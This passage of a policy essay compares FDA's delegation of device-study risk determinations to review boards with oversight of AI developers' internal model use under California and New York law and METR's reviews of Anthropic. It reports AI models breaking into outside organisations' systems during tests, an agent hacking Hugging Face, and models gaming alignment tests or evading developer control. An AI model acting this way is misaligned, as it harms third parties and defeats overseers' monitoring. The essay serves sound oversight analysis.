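Critics of the boards can accept every figure for hours and staff and still reject the conclusion that delegation is worthwhile, because that depends on whether the boards do the job. GAO found that neither agency had examined how well boards protect people, although federal bodies and others had been recommending such an evaluation since the late 1990s. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, by a research-ethics group, cites GAO's finding as a reason to begin work it calls "long overdue".

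GAO closed its fourth recommendation after HHS had asked an advisory committee for its views, held discussions at conferences and convened an expert panel in October 2024 to discuss four possible approaches. These steps met the part of the recommendation about consulting people, but HHS had adopted no new measure, so the critics' complaint remains unresolved.

The agencies have difficulty assessing how well a board protects subjects. Researchers have no validated measure of it, and a board is only one of several safeguards, so a trial may have no injuries because the surgeon was careful. When HHS and other agencies were revising their general rules on human research, they considered collecting reports of adverse events in a central database. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the results would be valid.

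Risk determinations are easier to evaluate than how well a board protected its subjects, because FDA can give a final answer on whether a study is SR, while there is no official answer on how well subjects were protected. GAO listed having boards review mock protocols as one approach. FDA could classify 20 invented device studies, send them to 50 boards and count how often the boards disagreed with its classifications. Unlike GAO's undercover test, this could include safe studies as well as dangerous ones, so it could also measure false alarms.

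Boards that know they are being tested will probably be more careful than usual, so their error rate on the test would be a lower limit on their everyday error rate. The test would also measure agreement with FDA, which is not quite the same as safety. Some disagreements would have more to do with the definition of significant risk than with the boards, but they would still be useful because FDA could add the disputed cases to its guidance.

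### Whether Medicare changes the incentive

Medicare coverage gives sponsors a reason to want an IDE, though they have several reasons to prefer an NSR finding. According to PolicyRisk's *CMS Invites Feedback on Medicare Data Collection Plans*, a summary of a federal notice, Medicare sorts devices in IDE studies into two categories. For a Category A device, which it considers experimental, Medicare may pay for patients' routine care but not for the device. For a Category B device, it may pay for both if the costs are reasonable and necessary and the study meets its other conditions. In a trial with many older patients, this coverage could be worth far more than the roughly $14,000 it costs to write an application.

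A sponsor doesn't need an approved FDA application for Medicare to cover a device. NSR devices fall automatically into the category that Medicare can cover, as the Johns Hopkins guide notes, while FDA may put an SR study's device in Category A instead. An FDA approval letter may still reassure a hospital's billing office more than a letter from a review board does. Medicare's coverage rules probably discourage sponsors from treating a study as outside the IDE rules more than from calling it NSR.

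### Proposals from 2026

Device companies pay FDA fees, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. The two sides renegotiate the terms every five years. In July 2026, FDA released a draft of the next agreement, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*. A Federal Register (2026) notice invited comments and announced a public meeting for August 5. HHS must send the final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, and the terms could still change (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026, *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter for Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled*).

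The draft mostly concerns getting devices to market. Its main list of review deadlines includes none for IDE decisions, which already have a 30-day limit. The draft would also make asking FDA for advice before a study easier. FDA would keep its goal of answering most such requests within 70 days and, by the end of 2027, add a 45-day procedure for focused follow-up questions. A sponsor unsure about a protocol might then be more willing to ask. However, Brossi and colleagues report that the faster procedure would carry a fee, which FDA would credit toward a later marketing application. An academic who only wants to publish could not recover that fee. A formal risk determination is a separate request with a 90-day target.

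Under the draft, companies would write the first version of the minutes and FDA would correct them. By September 2029, FDA would also have an online system that stores its informal exchanges with each applicant. If boards could look up FDA's advice there, a sponsor would find it much harder to misrepresent that advice by altering minutes. But the draft describes the system as a channel between FDA and the applicant, so a suspicious board would still have to contact FDA directly.

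The agreement may do little to relieve the shortage of reviewers. MedTech Dive reported that FDA's device center would disclose its staff numbers by office twice a year, but that the draft sets no specific hiring goals. FDA is also trying to make applications easier to prepare. In October 2026, the device center's news page, *CDRH New*, listed an electronic submission template for IDEs. If templates cut the 80 hours substantially, sponsors with borderline studies would have less reason to avoid the SR route, but FDA's reviewers would still have as much to read.

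In June 2026, FDA proposed delegating more of its drug oversight by having outside institutions help develop and review the protocols for first-in-human trials. An institution that reviewed a protocol it had helped write would be checking its own work, as a device sponsor does when it makes the first risk determination. The proposal would not change the device rules, but it raises the same problem of how FDA would learn when outside reviewers were wrong.

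## What the record shows for AI developers' internal use

AI companies usually use a new model for their own coding and research before they release it. The company decides for itself whether this internal use is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, much as a sponsor decides whether its study poses a nonsignificant risk. Both have a conflict of interest, because a finding of high risk would delay work they want to do. Some governments have begun to regulate this decision for AI, mostly by requiring companies to explain how they make it.

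### Who decides under the new laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

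The law defines the harm but lets each large developer decide which capabilities could cause it. The developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, and how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential. A developer must also publish a report on each new model when it deploys the model, but "deploy" means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it.

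New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and most of its duties. The two states' rules on internal-use summaries differ slightly, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes them as matching. A New York developer that wants a different schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, while a California developer only has to inform the state. The New York office can also adopt rules that require more reporting.

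Neither state requires anyone outside the company to check the assessment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that an earlier version of the act required third-party audits, but legislators dropped them. Illinois will require large developers to get an independent audit every year from 2028 under SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026.

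The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI centers on release. A company that signs it sets its own tiers of systemic risk and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the market. The code also calls for companies to assess risks during development, but a company may never report on a model it keeps internal.

Congress had passed none of the major federal AI bills by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how clearly they cover internal use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but the developer may have been using the model internally for months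 by then. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes much closer to covering internal use because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had also shared a draft bill with Congress. The bill would have replaced so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. This matters here because, in the United States, the duty to report on internal use comes from state law.

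### Five points of comparison

The table compares the device rules with the laws of California and New York. The comparison is an inference from the legal texts.

| | Device studies | Internal use of AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | "Potential for serious risk" to a subject, with no number | Numerical definition of catastrophe, plus capability thresholds that the developer sets |
| Independent second judge | IRB | None required |
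| Reports of "low-risk" decisions | None to FDA | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Power to overrule | FDA's determination is final | None over the developer's assessment |
| Inspection | FDA can inspect sponsors and boards | No inspection program |

The AI laws have stricter reporting requirements for low-risk decisions than the device rules do. They require a summary of "any assessment", which on a plain reading includes one that concludes the risk is low. FDA proposed a similar notice for devices in 1978 but dropped it. If an AI developer wrongly decides that its internal use is safe, the state will at least have a summary of that decision.

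However, the summary may arrive up to three months after the developer has started using the model, and the developer decides what goes into it. Both laws require the state office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the summaries. A California official who disagrees with a summary can ask questions but, unlike FDA under the 1978 draft, cannot order the company to treat the model as dangerous.

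The AI threshold is far more precise than "potential for serious risk", but it is also very high. Under both states' laws, a critical safety incident must involve death or injury, the realization of a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of real outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) does not describe any injuries. The four incidents probably did not qualify, so the company could probably have kept them from the state without breaking either law. It chose to publish them and notify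 the affected organizations.

A developer can also change its own thresholds, whereas a device sponsor cannot change the definition of significant risk. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. One reasonable argument for letting developers revise their thresholds is that they learn quickly what models can do. California requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But the developer does not need permission, and it may decide that a threshold is too strict when its newest model is close to reaching it.

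New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives a company's promises some legal force, but it may also discourage specific ones. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, criticized Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its main safety policy. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin said the new framework contained no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility and noted that the company had argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed. If Calvin is right, an attorney general could enforce little in the framework against dangerous internal use.

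### An outside check on one developer

Anthropic has let outsiders review some of its risk assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, roughly the pursuit of goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers work at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

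METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had as of July 2026, mainly because they were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

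The finding of low risk is less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low mainly because the models lack certain abilities, the finding may not hold for the next model, since AI developers usually try to make each model more capable than the last. A device sponsor, by contrast, can sometimes rely on a previous study of a similar catheter.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR was therefore in a similar position to a review board that reads a sponsor's explanation. It could ask for better evidence, as two of the boards in GAO's undercover test did, but it could not find a problem that had left no trace in the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, whereas an IRB does not need the sponsor's permission to announce that it disagrees. Anthropic made no redactions,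 and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had more access for its next review, which was closer to a risk determination because it considered whether the models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

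Part of the disagreement was about how to describe an estimated speedup close to the limit of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure might well be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

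The public wording, "not yet," was misleading because it gave readers little sign of how close the answer was. Suppose the estimate is 1.97 and its error is normally distributed, with an invented standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that the true speedup exceeds 2 is then about 44%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. A sponsor's brief explanation to a board may likewise give the conclusion without showing how narrowly the sponsor reached it.

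METR also made its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, and FDA protects sponsors' secrets for similar reasons. However, FDA's reviewers see the secrets and can refuse permission, while METR can only publish its opinion. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence that even the people who saw it could plausibly interpret in several ways.

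An earlier review shows how much an outside reviewer's own evidence can matter. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating research in any key field, supported the conclusion.

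That second source of evidence was available because Anthropic had released the model. If only employees could use a model, there would be no public reports, and METR could test it only if the company gave it access. Outside checks are therefore hardest to do on the models where they matter most. This is an inference from METR's account, but it fits the surgical gauze case, which came to light through a marketing application.

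Outside review can also improve a company's own searches. Anthropic found the first three of its hacking incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

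In mid-October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff members nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. METR's access is closer than an IRB normally has to a device company, but the arrangement is voluntary and does not give METR an IRB's power to stop work.

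METR ran a similar check, a pilot assessment of the AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favors assessing a whole company periodically over assessing one model at its public release. This seems right for internal use, because employees have been using a model before it is released. Periodic assessment would also let reviewers examine how models, monitoring and security work together, whereas a device determination covers only one study.

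### Should AI have an FDA?

Several authors have proposed learning from FDA, though mostly from its approval of products rather than its delegation of risk determinations. In *Safe before sale*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop (2023) drew on FDA's oversight of medicines and devices. They recommended putting the burden of proof on developers and giving regulators direct access to safety evidence.

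Carpenter and Ezell (2024) were more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?*, they argued that a simple version of FDA approval would suit advanced AI poorly because the product needing approval is hard to define, many people and companies build and use it, and nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate their probability. They did not reject approval altogether, and thought better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

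The objection about uncertainty is the most serious one for internal use. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that it may be too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety claims. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because training has taught it to game the test. An AI auditor would have nothing comparable to the decades of experience that a board can draw on when it is unsure about a bladder catheter. The board can also ask FDA for a final answer. A law could give an AI regulator the same authority, but that would not make the regulator's decisions reliable.

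This uncertainty is another reason to collect developers' decisions now, which FDA never did for NSR studies. If the states keep the internal-use summaries and developers keep the evidence behind them, a later reviewer with better methods could compare the predictions with what happened. California requires developers to keep the unredacted version of published documents for five years, but neither state has a similar rule for all the evidence behind an internal assessment.

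The device record applies only partly to AI developers' internal use, because the risks fall on different people. A device study mainly endangers subjects who have agreed to take part, whereas internal use of an AI model can harm people who have never heard of it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Developers cannot ask everyone at risk for consent, and no IRB looks after outsiders' interests. Models also change quickly, so an assessment may be out of date within weeks, as with AI medical software. The lack of consent and of an IRB makes the case for outside review stronger than it is for devices, but the speed of change makes that review harder to carry out.

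Cost is a weaker objection to universal review for AI than for devices, because few companies can train the most advanced models. Suppose ten developers each produced one internal-use assessment every three months, or 40 a year. If each review cost the roughly $109,000 that FDA spends per IDE application, including later supplements, the total would be about $4.4 million a year. Reviewing an AI assessment could well take more work, since the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report alone is more than 60 pages. Even at ten times the cost, the total would be $44 million a year, divided among companies that each have revenues above $500 million. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so a state could fund reviews the same way if it could hire people able to do them.
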